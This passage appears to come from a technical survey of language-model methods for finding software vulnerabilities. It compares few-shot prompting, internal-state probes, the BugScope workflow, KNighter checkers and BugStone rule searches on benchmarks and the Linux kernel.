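One variant that Hannan and colleagues tried supports this explanation. It starts with 20 random examples and doesn't update the prompt during the pass. On NodeMedic, random examples made Gemma answer "vulnerable" about nine times in ten, whether the code was safe or vulnerable, so its mistakes would have been mostly safe functions. When those mistakes became the examples, Gemma called almost everything safe and its accuracy fell to 27%. When the researchers instead used functions that Gemma had repeatedly judged correctly, it called everything vulnerable.

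The shift towards answering "vulnerable" did not occur in every test. On DiverseVul, Gemma shifted towards "not vulnerable" and found only 6% of the vulnerable functions. GPT-5-mini also found fewer vulnerable functions on all three C and C++ datasets. The researchers also tried three ways of combining the two methods, but none was reliably better across models and datasets.

### Telling a function from its fix

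A stricter test uses pairs of code samples from before and after a fix, and gives credit only if the model flags the vulnerable version and clears the fixed one, so a model that always answers "vulnerable" scores zero. *From Lab to Reality* (Lu and Lagaisse, 2025) uses such pairs in both the test and the prompt.

The researchers collected 263 pairs from Linux and Chromium by hand, all from vulnerabilities disclosed since May 2025. The four models they tested were released before then, so the fixes were unlikely to be in their training data. Each prompt contained an equal number of complete pairs from each project. They removed those pairs from the test and checked that no test function was an exact copy of an example.

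Examples helped one of the four models, Mistral-Small-24B, which went from about 11 correct pairs to 15. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B fell from 8 to 7, Qwen3-30B from 3 to 1 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite from 15 to 4. With or without examples, every model got fewer than 6% of the pairs right, while flipping a coin for each function would get 25%.

Scores can fall so far below a coin flip's because the models usually give both versions the same answer. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) consider a model that ignores the code and flags any function with probability *p*. It gets a pair right with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and exactly backwards with the same probability. They therefore subtract the share of reversed pairs from the share of correct ones, which gives this model an expected net score of zero whatever *p* is.

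Their formula casts doubt on Mistral's gain. With examples, Mistral flagged at least one affected function for 46% of vulnerabilities, up from 20%, so it was flagging code much more readily. That alone could produce four more correct pairs. Lu and Lagaisse also gave the models little opportunity to reason, because they asked for only a label, capped the answer at 384 tokens and turned off Qwen3's thinking mode.

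Safdar, Mateen and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *QuiLL*. For each test function, they retrieved five similar cases from a database and included a description of each in the prompt, with its vulnerable and fixed code. The models also had to explain their answers. All five models did better with the retrieved cases. GPT-4, for example, gave the right answer for the right reason 32.8% of the time with them and 22% without them.

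The test had only 30 snippets, taken from 15 vulnerabilities catalogued in 2023. The database covers vulnerabilities published up to July 2024, so unless somebody removed those 15, a search could return the bug being tested along with its fix. Even without that problem, the experiment couldn't separate the effect of the code from that of the descriptions.

### What a model's internal states contain

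A model might learn something useful from the examples and still give the wrong answer. Researchers can test for this with a probe, a small classifier they train to predict the label from the numbers inside the model as it processes the code.

Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, used the SVEN dataset to test three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with labelled examples in the prompt. The prompt described one type of vulnerability and gave two vulnerable and two safe examples.

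| Model size (billions of parameters) | Model's own answer, with examples | Probe, no examples in prompt | Probe, examples in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 66% | 69% |
| 7 | 49% | 68% | 79% |
| 14 | 40% | 75% | 82% |

The models' internal states were more informative when the prompt included examples, but the models' own answers stayed at or below chance. Without examples, the input seems to have been only the code, so the description of the vulnerability or the question itself may account for part of the gain. The probe also learned from 50 to 150 labelled functions of each type, far more than the prompt contained.

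Probes do much worse on harder data. In *REVA*, Lbath and Amini (2026) tested a probe with three models from 2026. It labelled about 60% of the test functions correctly, 7 to 9 percentage points more than the models' direct answers, but it was trained on all 3,789 of PrimeVul's training pairs.

A probe may also be detecting the style of a fix. In the pairs that Cichoń and Dmitruk used, the fixed version is longer 87.5% of the time, because fixes usually add code. They therefore looked at pairs of nearly equal length. Their probes typically ranked the vulnerable version above its fix in 78% of these, compared with 64% for a method based on word frequencies. But on 125 pairs where the fix removed code, the probes' typical figure was 55%, close to chance. A probe that responds to added checks would behave like this, and it would not help find a check that is present but wrong, as in `share`.

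### Labels that a single function cannot justify

All these tests assume that someone could tell from the function alone whether it is vulnerable. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) checked this by hand in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*. They took 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three popular datasets, and two researchers examined each function along with the change that fixed it.

Only 47 of the labels were right in Devign, 39 in BigVul and 65 in DiverseVul. Many errors arose because the datasets label every function that a security fix changes as vulnerable. For example, if a programmer repairs an overflow by adding a size parameter to one function, every function that calls it has to change too, and so gets the label.

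None of the 151 functions that were actually vulnerable could be identified as vulnerable without seeing other code. One function, from the machine-learning library TensorFlow, divides by a parameter called `num_splits` and crashes if it is zero. Like `share`, it is dangerous only if some caller passes zero, and labelled examples of other functions can't show whether any caller does.

This objection applies only partly to paired tests. A model that assumes the worst about callers could flag the version of a function that lacks a check and clear the version that has one, but it would fail whenever the fixed version still looked unsafe for another reason. Supplying context may not solve the problem either. Lbath and Amini gave their models the function's call sites, the signatures of the functions it calls and a description of likely threats, and removing all of it lowered accuracy by only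 1.9 points, which was not statistically significant. They note that PrimeVul's functions are short and expect context to matter more for bugs that span several functions.

A second objection is that models can get good scores from surface features. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only how often each word occurred in a function. It did about as well as leading detectors on the same datasets. Lbath and Amini likewise warn that detectors can exploit code metrics, such as a function's length or number of branches. Habib and Pradel found this problem when their network learned to flag every method that declares `equals`. Similar examples in a prompt could encourage a model to rely on surface features if functions from one project or of one type mostly share a label.

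### Small models, poor labels or the wrong examples

Labelling errors account for only part of the weak results. If 65% of DiverseVul's "vulnerable" labels and all of its "safe" labels are right, a perfect auditor would agree with about 82% of the labels in a balanced test. GPT-5-mini agreed with about 60%. It did worse on PrimeVul, whose creators took particular care over labels.

Small models don't fully explain this either. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested much larger models without examples, allowing up to 32,768 tokens for each answer. The table shows how three of them and the small Qwen3-8B did on 1,000 pairs.

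| Model | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% |

The larger models reversed fewer pairs than Qwen3-8B, so their answers were less random, but they still gave the same answer for both functions in most pairs. GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 of the four but the fewest correct pairs. Half of the 1,000 pairs came from vulnerabilities that researchers had reproduced by running the code, which can confirm that a bug is real but not that a reader could spot it in one function. Even if all 254 pairs that Grok got right were among those 500, it would have failed on nearly half of them.

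*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) also reports that large models flag too much safe code. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three others wrongly flagged 10% to 50% of safe functions. A model specialised for security work wrongly flagged 9.7%, which the researchers take as an argument for specialised models.

Neither result shows how much a frontier model would gain from examples. Cichoń and Dmitruk gave their models none, and there appears to be no published test of 2026's frontier models on such pairs with and without examples. GPT-5-mini's gain of ten Python functions slightly suggests that examples would help a stronger model when the evidence of a bug is visible in the function, but its results in C cast doubt on whether they would help when that evidence isn't visible there.

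The choice of examples probably also contributed to the poor results. In theory, near-identical examples help because each can rule out a wrong version of the same rule, but this requires them all to concern one bug pattern. Hannan and colleagues asked whether a function had any vulnerability at all, and their PrimeVul test alone covered 58 types. Twenty examples of assorted bugs, labelled yes or no without explanation, share no single rule for a model to find. Yu and colleagues did match their examples to one type and describe it, but the models still did no better than guessing. However, those were small models working from four examples and answering without reasoning.

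Unlike these tests, BugScope looks for one pattern at a time, collects code from outside the function, and turns its examples into written instructions. Guo and colleagues tested this last step by comparing it with putting undistilled bug reports in the prompt.

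## BugScope: turning a few bug reports into an auditing procedure

In BugScope, a model first turns one report per bug pattern into a written procedure, which covers where to look, what other code to collect and what counts as evidence of a bug. The model then follows the procedure to audit other projects. Guo and colleagues released a first version in July 2025 and revised the method and the tests in 2026.

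### From a bug report to a procedure

In the revised version, the teaching case for insufficient zero checks is a real bug in the Linux kernel. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Divide-By-Zero Detection with Affirmative Evidence*, report finding it with Wit, an analysis tool they designed by hand. (Yiyuan Guo led that work, and Jinyao Guo leads BugScope.) The kernel assigns processors to hardware queues, roughly like this:

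```c
unsigned pick(unsigned n, unsigned q) { return q % n; }

unsigned q = 0;                     /* n is the number of queues */
for (cpu = 0; cpu < cpus; cpu++) {
    if (q < n)
        map[cpu] = pick(n, q++);
    else if (first_sibling == cpu)
        map[cpu] = pick(n, q++);    /* runs even if n is 0 */
}
```

The `%` operator computes the remainder of a division, so it fails when `n` is zero. The check `q < n` protects the first call to `pick`. But if there are no queues, the check is false and the program can reach the second call, which divides by zero.

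An agent reads the bug report, looks up the fix in the project's history, and collects the file and function names for the model, along with the code before and after the fix.

Many wrong rules can fit a single pair, as they did with `share`, so the model writes more examples, some buggy and some similar but correct, and briefly explains each one. It is prompted to vary the operation where the bug appears, the location of the relevant code and the evidence that the bug is real. One of its divide-by-zero examples computes `10 % s`, where `s` comes from an environment variable, a setting outside the program. In another, the caller checks that `x` is positive and the program then divides by `x - 10`, which is zero when `x` is 10.

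The model then writes the procedure, which starts with a seed finder. This is a short query for Tree-sitter, a library that parses source code. For division by zero, the query returns every `/` and `%` in the code. The seed finder is the only part of the procedure that works like a traditional checker.

The second part is a set of retrieval rules, which specify what to follow from a seed, in which direction and when to stop. For division by zero, the agent works backwards from the divisor through the calculations and conditions that affect it, including those in other functions. The stopping conditions keep the search manageable. In the environment-variable example, the agent can stop once it reaches the call that reads the variable. The value could be anything, so it doesn't matter how the program chose which variable to read.

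The third part is the detection guidelines, which describe the evidence needed to report a bug. For example, a divisor is suspect if the program sets it to zero or takes it from outside the program. It is also suspect if a check treats zero as a boundary value, even if no line sets the divisor to zero. The model applies the guidelines to its examples, analyzes any it misclassifies, and revises the guidelines until it classifies every example correctly.

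This last test is limited because the model wrote most of the examples, and only the original report and its fix came from elsewhere. If the model is wrong about division by zero, the same error can appear in both the examples and the guidelines, and the two will still agree.

In the July 2025 version, writing the rules for one bug pattern took less than two minutes and cost about six cents.

### Auditing a new project

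Suppose the audited project contains `share`. The seed finder returns the division `total / u`. The retrieval agent works backwards from `u` and finds the inadequate guard. In the July 2025 version, the agent crossed at most three function boundaries and merged the code it collected into one simplified function, to reduce the irrelevant code given to the model.

A second agent compares this code with the detection guidelines. If it finds a bug, it writes down the path through the code that leads to the failure and explains it. A validator, whose instructions are the same for every bug pattern, then checks the report independently and can reject it.

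The stopping conditions can also cause mistakes. One rule for division by zero ends the search as soon as the agent finds evidence. In `share`, the guard is evidence, so an agent that applied this rule literally would stop before it reached the caller. If the caller contains `if (members > 0)`, the division is safe, but the validator can't consider a check the agent never collected.

### Results on 33 known bugs

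The revised benchmark has 33 bugs from 21 open-source C and C++ projects. Twelve are out-of-bounds errors, in which a program reads or writes outside a block of memory, 12 are divisions by zero, and nine are memory leaks, in which a program never releases memory it has finished with. These three types break down into seven patterns. For instance, an out-of-bounds error may come from an offset that is too large, a negative offset, or an overflow when the program calculates how much memory to allocate.

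With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, BugScope found 29 of the 33 bugs, a recall of 87.88%. It also reported eight real bugs not in the benchmark and made six false reports, so its precision was 37/43, or 86.05%. Its F1 score was 0.87, compared with 0.84 when it used either DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's o4-mini.

The main comparison is with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Guo and colleagues gave it the same seven teaching examples, one per pattern, and asked it to write its own guidelines and apply them to the file that contained each bug. It could also search and read other files. They ran it once with Sonnet 3.7 and once with the newer Opus 4.6. The table also includes RepoAudit, an earlier auditing agent by some of the same researchers, and two versions of BugScope, each with a part removed. Each cell shows the number of known bugs found, followed by the number of false reports.

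| System | Out of bounds (12 bugs) | Division by zero (12 bugs) | Memory leaks (9 bugs) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BugScope | 11 / 4 | 9 / 1 | 9 / 1 | 0.87 |
| BugScope without context retrieval | 4 / 3 | 4 / 1 | 6 / 4 | 0.52 |
| BugScope with prompts written straight from reports | 10 / 15 | 4 / 6 | 7 / 7 | 0.54 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 3.7 | 3 / 5 | 6 / 6 | 4 / 1 | 0.47 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 3 / 3 | 8 / 4 | 3 / 2 | 0.51 |
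| RepoAudit | 2 / 7 | 4 / 20 | 8 / 1 | 0.38 |

Two commercial reviewers, Cursor's BugBot and CodeRabbit, scored 0.43 and 0.29. They received each file as a proposed change, without teaching examples, so their scores are weak evidence about learning. Infer scored 0.05, partly because many of the projects would not build with it and because it has no checker for division by zero.

### What happens without each part

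Guo and colleagues used Claude 3.7 for two ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a system to see how much worse it gets.

In the first, they removed the retrieval agent and gave the detection agent only the file that contained the bug. BugScope's recall fell from 87.88% to 42.42% (14 of the 33 bugs). For insufficient zero checks, it found one of the eight bugs, down from five. This supports the objection to single-function tests, because the same model with the same kind of guidelines missed most of the bugs when given too little code. Detection of leaks fell less, perhaps because the evidence for a leak is more often within one file.

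The second ablation skipped the step of generating examples, so the model wrote its prompts directly from the bug reports. This version produced 24 correct reports. The paper's text gives 38 false ones, but its results table gives 28, which matches both the sum for the seven patterns and the stated precision of 46.15%. Either figure is far higher than the full system's six false reports.

The effect depended on the type of bug. For out-of-bounds errors, the simpler prompts found almost as many known bugs as the full system (10 versus 11) but made 15 false reports instead of 4. For division by zero, they missed more than half of the bugs the full system found. The rule that was reduced to "is there a check?" helps to explain this.

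Parts of BugScope correspond roughly to the three explanations for human auditors' success: retrieval to system knowledge, the guidelines to learned patterns, and the seed finder to directed attention. The first ablation removed the whole retrieval agent, including the seed finder, so some of the lost recall may come from the lack of direction rather than from missing code.

Neither ablation removed the teaching examples. The version with simpler prompts still started from the real bug reports but lacked the model's elaboration of them. To measure what the reports contribute, the researchers would have to keep every step and replace each report with a one-sentence description, such as "a check on the divisor that does not rule out zero". The model might write much the same variants from that description. The researchers also didn't test guidelines built from buggy examples alone, so the benefit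 of similar correct code is unmeasured here too.

### Examples or workflow?

Claude Code's results suggest that the examples alone are not enough. Using the same model and the same seven examples, it found 13 of the 33 bugs, while BugScope found 29. Guo and colleagues write that Claude Code's guidelines stuck too closely to the code in the examples and that it often failed to recognise adequate guards.

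Part of the gap may come from effort. BugScope judged each of 546 seeds separately, which took over four hours and cost $63. The researchers report no cost for Claude Code, but an agent that reads through a file and lists suspected bugs may have examined far fewer places. The gap also varies by type of bug. With Opus 4.6, Claude Code found eight of the 12 divisions by zero and made four false reports, while BugScope found nine and made one. Claude Code did much worse than BugScope on out-of-bounds errors and leaks. The researchers did not run BugScope with Opus 4.6, so the comparison doesn't show how much a stronger model would gain from the steps BugScope imposes.

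*RepoAudit* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses such steps without learning from bug reports. Short hand-written programs find the starting points, such as null values. The model then traces each value through one function at a time, moving into callers and called functions when the value does. Validators reject reports whose steps are in an impossible order or whose conditions contradict each other. The prompts include worked examples, but these show the model how to trace a value, not what a particular bug looks like.

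On 15 projects, RepoAudit found 40 real bugs and made 11 false reports. Removing the validators raised the false reports to 38, and removing the instruction to reduce each function to its relevant statements cut the real bugs found to 21. When the researchers gave a model the functions involved in the 40 bugs, with worked examples and a request to reason step by step but no workflow, it found 10 of them. This comparison favours RepoAudit because it uses only bugs that RepoAudit had found, but a drop of three-quarters is still large.

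In BugScope's benchmark, RepoAudit found eight of the nine leaks with one false report, so it nearly matched BugScope without a teaching example. RepoAudit may have had an advantage, because BugScope's leak cases come from the RepoAudit paper. But the six-project test described below produced a similar result on leaks new to both systems.

RepoAudit did badly on the other two bug types, division by zero and out-of-bounds errors, but it was not designed for them. BugScope's researchers added the rules for both. Their divide-by-zero rule looked for a literal zero that reaches the divisor, and they call it overly restrictive. RepoAudit's overall F1 of 0.38 therefore mostly measures rules written for the comparison.

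Wit already had better rules, which use two kinds of evidence. Source evidence is a zero or an outside value that flows into the divisor. Bound evidence is a comparison that suggests two values may be equal. In the Linux bug, the code compares `q` with `n` while `q` is zero, so Wit infers that `n` may be zero too. BugScope's guidelines describe nearly the same kinds of evidence.

Because Wit requires evidence, an average of 22% of its reports across 12 projects were false, compared with 86% for a version that reported every division it couldn't prove safe. BugScope's prompt for writing extra examples has a similar requirement, asking the model for patterns that would let an auditor conclude with confidence that a bug is present. The researchers built that requirement into the workflow, so the model did not have to learn it from the bug report. The July 2025 version also included human-written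 hints, such as to consider the range of a number or the different names for one piece of memory.

So most of BugScope's measured advantage probably comes from the workflow and what the model already knows. The bug report may mainly specify which pattern to look for. That would still be useful, because it lets someone create a procedure for a new pattern in minutes, whereas Wit's researchers had to design an algorithm for one type of bug. But it would be different from teaching the model a pattern it did not know.

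### How much the benchmark can show

BugScope found 29 of the 33 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval for its recall of about 73% to 95%. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 found 14, with an interval of about 27% to 59%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Recall on single patterns is much less certain. BugScope found all four bugs in each of four patterns, but finding four out of four is compatible with a true recall of little more than 50% for that pattern.

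These intervals treat the 33 bugs as a random sample, but they came from earlier research papers. All 12 divisions by zero are bugs that Wit had found, so they tend to have at least one of the two kinds of evidence that Wit looks for. Guo and colleagues studied 87 publicly recorded divide-by-zero vulnerabilities for the Wit paper and found neither kind in 23 of them (26%). BugScope's recall of nine out of 12 is therefore weak evidence of how well it finds bugs that lack both.

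The researchers also sorted the test cases into patterns according to the guidelines that BugScope had learned. This could have made the benchmark easier if it led them to leave out bugs that fitted no guideline. They don't seem to have dropped any divide-by-zero bugs, because the 14 in the July 2025 benchmark match, project by project, the 14 of Wit's bugs that developers had confirmed.

Of the 33 test cases, 30 come from a different project than their pattern's teaching case. The exceptions are two Linux bugs and one in memcached, a program for storing data in memory. One file from the compression tool zstd also appears in both the teaching and test sets, under different patterns. BugScope found every bug in the two patterns that include the exceptions, so without those three its recall would be 26 out of 30, or 87%. This is good evidence that its procedures work on unfamiliar projects,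 whether or not the model needed the examples to write them.

Some of the bugs may have been in the models' training data, since their reports and fixes were public. That could have inflated every score from Claude 3.7. It is less of a problem for the ablations, because they used the same model on the same bugs.

### What changed from the July 2025 version

In the July 2025 version of the paper, BugScope found 36 of 40 test cases, with 87.04% precision. The researchers had given it one or two buggy examples and one to three non-buggy ones for each pattern. If any of these were among the 40 test cases, BugScope was partly tested on bugs it had already been shown. The revision uses seven of the 40 cases, one per pattern, as teaching examples and tests BugScope on the other 33.

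It is unclear from the results whether that happened. The difference between the two versions' totals implies that Claude 3.7 had found all seven of the later teaching cases, while DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini had each found six. A model that had seen the answers would be expected to find all seven, but a system that finds 88% of bugs would also do so about 40% of the time. The two misses are slight evidence against an overlap, though a model can also fail on its own teaching example. In any case, removing the seven cases lowered recall only from 90% to 88%.

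This comparison assumes that the revision reuses the 2025 results, as it seems to. For every pattern under Claude 3.7, the seeds, bugs found, false reports, time and cost are equal to or lower than in 2025. Dropping seven cases from the old results would have this effect, whereas a new run would probably have raised some of the times and costs. If so, the F1 of 0.87 measures the 2025 learning stage, which had several examples per pattern, rather than the revised stage, which starts from a single report.

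The revision's case studies present two bugs that BugScope found and both commercial reviewers missed, one in the routing software frr and the other in a Linux tool that converts logo images. Both bugs appear to be among the seven teaching cases, so BugScope's success on them is no longer a test of what it learned.

### Six projects and the Linux kernel

In the benchmark, BugScope examined seeds only in files known to contain a bug. Guo and colleagues also ran it on six large projects without this restriction, randomly sampling 100 seeds per bug type in each project, 1,800 in all. BugScope reported 80 real bugs and made 24 false reports, a precision of 76.92%.

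On the same seeds, RepoAudit reported 59 real bugs and 51 false positives. The two tools were close on memory leaks, where BugScope reported 64 real bugs and 15 false positives, and RepoAudit reported 58 and 14. On the other two bug types combined, BugScope reported 16 real bugs and nine false positives, while RepoAudit reported one and 37.

BugScope's precision was lower here than in the benchmark mainly because real bugs were rarer. For division by zero, it made about two-thirds fewer false reports per seed than in the benchmark, yet its precision fell from 94% to 67%.

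Two of the paper's authors judged each report and a third settled disagreements. They counted a bug as real only when all three agreed. Developers confirmed or fixed 73 of the 80 bugs, which is a useful outside check because people assessing their own system may be generous. Nobody knows how many bugs BugScope missed in these projects, so recall can't be calculated from this run.

For a separate run on the Linux kernel, the researchers used patches from earlier research as teaching examples and looked for similar bugs in the latest version. They covered seven types, including null pointers, wrong error codes and values that a program reads before setting them. BugScope made 112 reports, of which the researchers judged 102 to be real, a precision of 91.07%. Null pointers accounted for 39 of the 102. (The paper's abstract gives a total of 184 new bugs, two more than the two runs add up to.)

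The teaching patches and the audited code both came from Linux, so this run tests whether a learned pattern works elsewhere in the same project. The results also have much weaker outside confirmation than those for the six projects, since kernel developers had fixed or acknowledged only 12 of the 102 bugs. The lack of response doesn't make the other 90 reports wrong, but only the researchers have judged them to be bugs.

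## Using past patches to write checkers and search for similar bugs

BugScope uses a model to judge every seed. Alternatively, a model can analyze an example once and write a checker, which ordinary software then runs over as much code as needed.

Researchers automated parts of this process before KNighter, the main system of this type. In 2015, Yamaguchi and colleagues inferred search patterns for C code from existing calls to a risky function, by working out how data usually reaches it and what checks come first. AutoChecker (2024) gave a language model a rule and a set of test programs, both supplied by people, and the model extended a Java checker to handle each test in turn. KNighter (2025) gets both the rule and the tests from a patch, the recorded change that fixed a bug. The developer's explanation helps the model state the rule, and the code before and after the patch serves as the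 test.

### How KNighter turns a patch into a checker

In *KNighter*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) illustrate the process with a fix to a Linux driver, which looks roughly like this:

```c
p = devm_kzalloc(dev, size, GFP_KERNEL);
if (!p)                     /* the patch adds this check */
    return -ENOMEM;
p->host = host;
```

The function `devm_kzalloc` reserves memory and returns null if it fails. Without the null check, the last line could then crash the system. The kernel uses this function more than 7,000 times, and developers had fixed the same missing check at least six times since 2017.

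The model reads the patch, the developer's explanation and the whole function, then describes the bug pattern. KNighter favours narrow patterns. A rule about every function that can return null would cover more bugs than a rule about `devm_kzalloc` alone, but it would be much harder to program because the checker would have to identify all those functions.

Next, the model plans the checker and writes it as an extension to the Clang Static Analyzer, an open-source tool that follows possible paths through a program. When a path calls `devm_kzalloc`, the checker marks the returned memory as unchecked. It removes the mark if the path tests the pointer, and reports a bug if the path uses the memory while it is still marked. The checker also tracks copies of the pointer, so a test of one copy counts for the others. If the checker doesn't compile, the error messages go back to the model, which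 gets up to five attempts to repair it.

KNighter then runs the checker on the files from before and after the patch. A checker counts as valid if it makes fewer reports on the patched files than on the originals, and fewer than 50 on the patched files. This test rejects a rule that flags every use of `devm_kzalloc`, because that rule would flag both versions. But comparing the two versions can't reveal that a rule is too narrow, as the `share` example showed.

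To find rules that are too broad, KNighter scans the entire kernel. If a checker produces 20 or more reports, a model reviews five of them, and KNighter revises the checker if more than one looks false. In the `devm_kzalloc` example, the checker did not recognise the guard `if (unlikely(!pmx))`, in which `unlikely` is only a hint to the compiler that the condition is rarely true. The wrongly flagged code becomes a new clean example, so the revised checker must stop flagging it and still distinguish the original buggy code from the patched version.

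### Yield and false alarms

Yang and colleagues tried to generate checkers from 61 patches covering ten types of bug, and got valid ones for 39. They considered 37 of these usable, 26 without refinement and 11 after it. The checkers averaged 126 lines of code and cost about 24 cents per patch to write. However, the prompts relied on three worked examples that took people about 40 hours to prepare.

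When KNighter failed, it had usually identified the bug pattern correctly. Of the 22 patches without a valid checker, the researchers attributed 13 to a program that didn't implement the plan correctly, seven to a wrong plan, and only two to an inaccurate bug pattern. KNighter did worst on buffer overflows, failing on three of five patches, and on use-after-free bugs (in which a program uses memory it has already released), failing on four of seven.

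Sixteen of the 37 usable checkers reported nothing in the whole kernel. The kernel may contain no more bugs of those types, or the checkers may detect only the bug they were based on. A checker qualified if it produced few reports, so the procedure could not distinguish between these explanations.

The other 21 checkers produced reports, which a model filtered. The researchers judged 61 of the 90 reports it kept to be real bugs and the other 29 (32.2%) to be false alarms. Most of the false alarms came from mishandling conditions in the program, such as an earlier check that a pointer was valid.

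The filter contributes a lot to that figure. In a separate test, the researchers sampled 79 unfiltered reports from the valid checkers, and only seven were real bugs. The filter kept all seven and rejected 50 of the 72 false reports. Seven is too few to show that the filter rarely rejects real bugs, since one that lost a third of them would still keep all seven about 6% of the time. Of the 29 reports the filter kept, 22 (76%) were false, far more than 32.2%, perhaps because the sample included checkers that had not yet been refined.

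### KNighter's results on Linux

KNighter's checkers found 92 new bugs in Linux. Developers confirmed 77 of them and fixed 57, and 30 received CVE numbers, the public identifiers for security flaws. An earlier version of the paper by Yang and colleagues listed the same 92 bugs but only 16 CVE numbers. The bugs had been in the kernel for an average of 4.3 years, although 26 were less than a year old.

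The 61 patches led to about two-thirds of the 92 bugs. After null-pointer checkers proved productive, the researchers collected another 100 null-pointer patches, which led to 30 more bugs. In all, 54 of the 92 were null-pointer bugs.

Some of the bugs found this way matched a less obvious pattern from another part of the kernel. One patch fixed a function that freed a network device while later code in the function still used the device's memory. The patch moved the call that frees the device to the end of the function. The resulting checker found a different network driver that also freed its device too early.

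Yang and colleagues also ran Smatch, a set of human-written checkers for Linux. It produced 4,840 errors and warnings but found none of KNighter's bugs. For example, its checkers do not account for `devm_kzalloc` returning null. This shows that the patches contained information missing from Smatch, but not that KNighter is better overall, because the researchers did not count the real bugs that only Smatch found. Kernel developers already use Smatch, so they have probably fixed many of the bugs it can detect.

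### BugStone: one rule, many places

A model can also use a patch to search for related bugs itself. In *One Bug, Hundreds Behind*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) present BugStone, which turns one patch into a short rule. One such rule is that `create_singlethread_workqueue` may return null, so the calling code must check the result before using it. An ordinary program lists every call to the function. The model then receives the rule and the whole function around each call, and judges whether the code breaks the rule. The kernel had 197 calls to `create_singlethread_workqueue`. The model flagged 10, and people confirmed that four broke the rule. Three of those four were bugs like the original.

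The researchers tested this method on 770 pairs of buggy and fixed code from Linux, grouped into 80 bug patterns. They used one further patch per pattern as the teaching example. The table shows how often each of three of their six models flagged the buggy version and cleared the fixed one.

| Information given with the code | Llama 4 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3% | 29.1% | 37.3% |
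| Example patch | 63.9% | 71.9% | 77.8% |
| Rule written by an expert | 72.8% | 76.7% | 79.9% |
| Rule generated from the patch | 79.1% | 80.8% | 83.1% |
| Generated rule and example patch | 77.0% | 80.9% | 84.1% |

BugScope's tests left open whether a model needs the example if it already has a short description of the pattern. Here an expert's rule worked better than the example itself, and adding the example to the generated rule made little difference for these three models. So the example seems to add little once someone has put a pattern like this into words, though it was still useful as the source of the generated rule.

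The scores are far higher than in the paired tests of general vulnerability detection, where small models with examples got fewer than 6% of pairs right. BugStone's task is easier, because each rule specifies the function to check and the step that may be missing. Of the 135 rules the researchers used in the kernel, 111 required code either to check whether a call failed or to release something if a later step fails. The researchers also left out 1,021 of the 1,910 patches they had collected, including those for bugs that depend on complex interactions between functions. They designed the rule format after studying the same collection of patches, which may also have made the test somewhat easier.

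For the full kernel, BugStone listed 148,664 places to check, and Llama 4 flagged 22,568 (15%) of them. The researchers examined a random sample of 400 flagged places and confirmed 246 violations, a precision of 61.5%, compared with 92.2% on the benchmark. Violations are rarer in the kernel than in the benchmark, which would cause a drop of about this size. If one place in ten broke its rule and the model made errors at the same rates as on the benchmark, it would flag about 15% of places with a precision of 57%.

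If the sample is representative, the kernel contains nearly 14,000 such violations, but many are minor. Of the 246 confirmed cases, 22 could make the kernel use an invalid pointer and 80 could leak memory or other resources. Another 85 were type errors, such as storing a number in a type too small for it, and the rest included performance problems. Some violations were deliberate. For instance, certain start-up functions do not handle errors because, maintainers explained, failures are unlikely at that stage and the module exits if one occurs. Wu and colleagues had not yet reported most of their findings, because so many reports could overwhelm the maintainers.

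### Searching further from the patch

BugStone's rules mostly concern the same function as the original bug. In *SpecAuditor* (2026), Lin and Chen try to extend each rule to functions that do a similar job. One patch fixed code that failed to release a temporary file created by `ovl_do_tmpfile`. From this patch, their system inferred that temporary files created by `d_tmpfile` must also be released.

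Such analogies can mislead. Both `kzalloc` and `devm_kzalloc` reserve memory, but the kernel automatically releases memory from `devm_kzalloc`, while the program has to release memory from `kzalloc`. The model therefore reads each new function's code and examples of its use before writing a rule. Lin and Chen judged 84% of the new rules to be correct.

The researchers started from 100 patches and kept 81 rules that flagged the code before the patch but not after it. The system derived another 314 rules from these. The search produced 297 reports, and the researchers judged 71 of them (24%) to be real bugs. Most of the others flagged questionable code that was not a bug. Maintainers confirmed 52 of the 71 bugs and fixed 37. Extending the rules did help, since 16 of the 31 rules that the 71 bugs broke did not come directly from any patch.

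*BugAuditor* (2026) finds places in a project where developers have guarded against a problem, infers what the guard is for, and searches for similar code that lacks it. It needs no past patch and, in effect, learns from non-buggy examples alone. This could reveal bugs that nobody has fixed before, but a missing guard is not always a mistake, because the calling code may already have made the check, as it did for `share`.

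Google's Big Sleep gives the model more freedom, as an agent that can explore a program's code and test it. Google's researchers showed it recent changes to SQLite, a widely used database engine, and asked it to look for related problems that were still unfixed. It found a memory error that let the program write just before the start of a buffer. According to Google Project Zero (2024), existing automated testing, including SQLite's own, had missed the error. Willison (2024) notes that the agent used Gemini 1.5 Pro and that the developers fixed the bug before it reached a release.

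The team thought that searching for variants of a known bug suited the models of the time better than open-ended research, and that an earlier bug was a useful starting point. One success can't show how often the approach works, or whether the bug could have been found without the earlier change. *A flood of useful security reports* (2026) describes how, by February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was finding vulnerabilities with far less guidance.

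### Written checkers and model judgement compared

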